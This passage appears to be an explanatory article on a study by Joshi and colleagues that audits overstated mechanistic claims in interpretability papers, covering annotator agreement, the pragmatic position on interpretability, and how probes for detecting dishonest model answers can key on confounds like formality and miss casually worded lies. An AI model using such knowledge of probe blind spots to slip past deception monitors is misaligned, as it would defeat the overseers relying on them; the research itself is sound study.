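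The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight. Seven models then classified all the claims again. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the claim, below the target of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven agreed on the level of the claim in 34% of cases. When Opus 4.5 worked from a single fixed prompt, it found overstated wording in 41.9% of claims instead of 53.5%. "Roughly half" is therefore a loose estimate. Joshi and colleagues also warn against using it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy, since a paper can describe a sound experiment in words that are too strong.

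### Usefulness without a mechanism

One response is to stop making claims about mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues describe a pragmatic position that Neel Nanda and colleagues put forward in 2025. On this view, researchers should pick a practical goal, such as detecting dishonest answers, choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to it, and judge a method by the resulting behaviour, not by measures such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Work on editing facts gives this position some support, since ROME could change a model's answers even though tracing where a fact was stored hardly helped to predict where an edit would work.

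Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail at the real goal. Suppose the dishonest answers in a test also happen to be more formal. A probe that responds to formality could then detect them as well as one that responds to dishonesty, but it would miss dishonest answers that are worded casually. In practice, probes have failed on new kinds of data, and some edited models have gone back to the old fact when someone rephrased the question.

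Someone has to suspect that a probe is responding to formality before they can test for it, and that suspicion is already a partial explanation of how the probe works. This counts against a reply that a pragmatist could make, that the remedy is a better test, with casual lies and formal truths in it, and that this requires no theory of the mechanism.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because Joshi and colleagues accept that different tasks need different amounts of explanation. A probe that sorts answers into two classes needs only a boundary between them, which many descriptions of the activations preserve. But a researcher who wants to edit one piece of knowledge without disturbing others has to separate the individual variables. Applied papers also had the lowest average rate of overstated wording in the audit, 35%, compared with 64% for papers on circuits. Words like "encodes"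 are less necessary when reporting how well a monitoring system performs.
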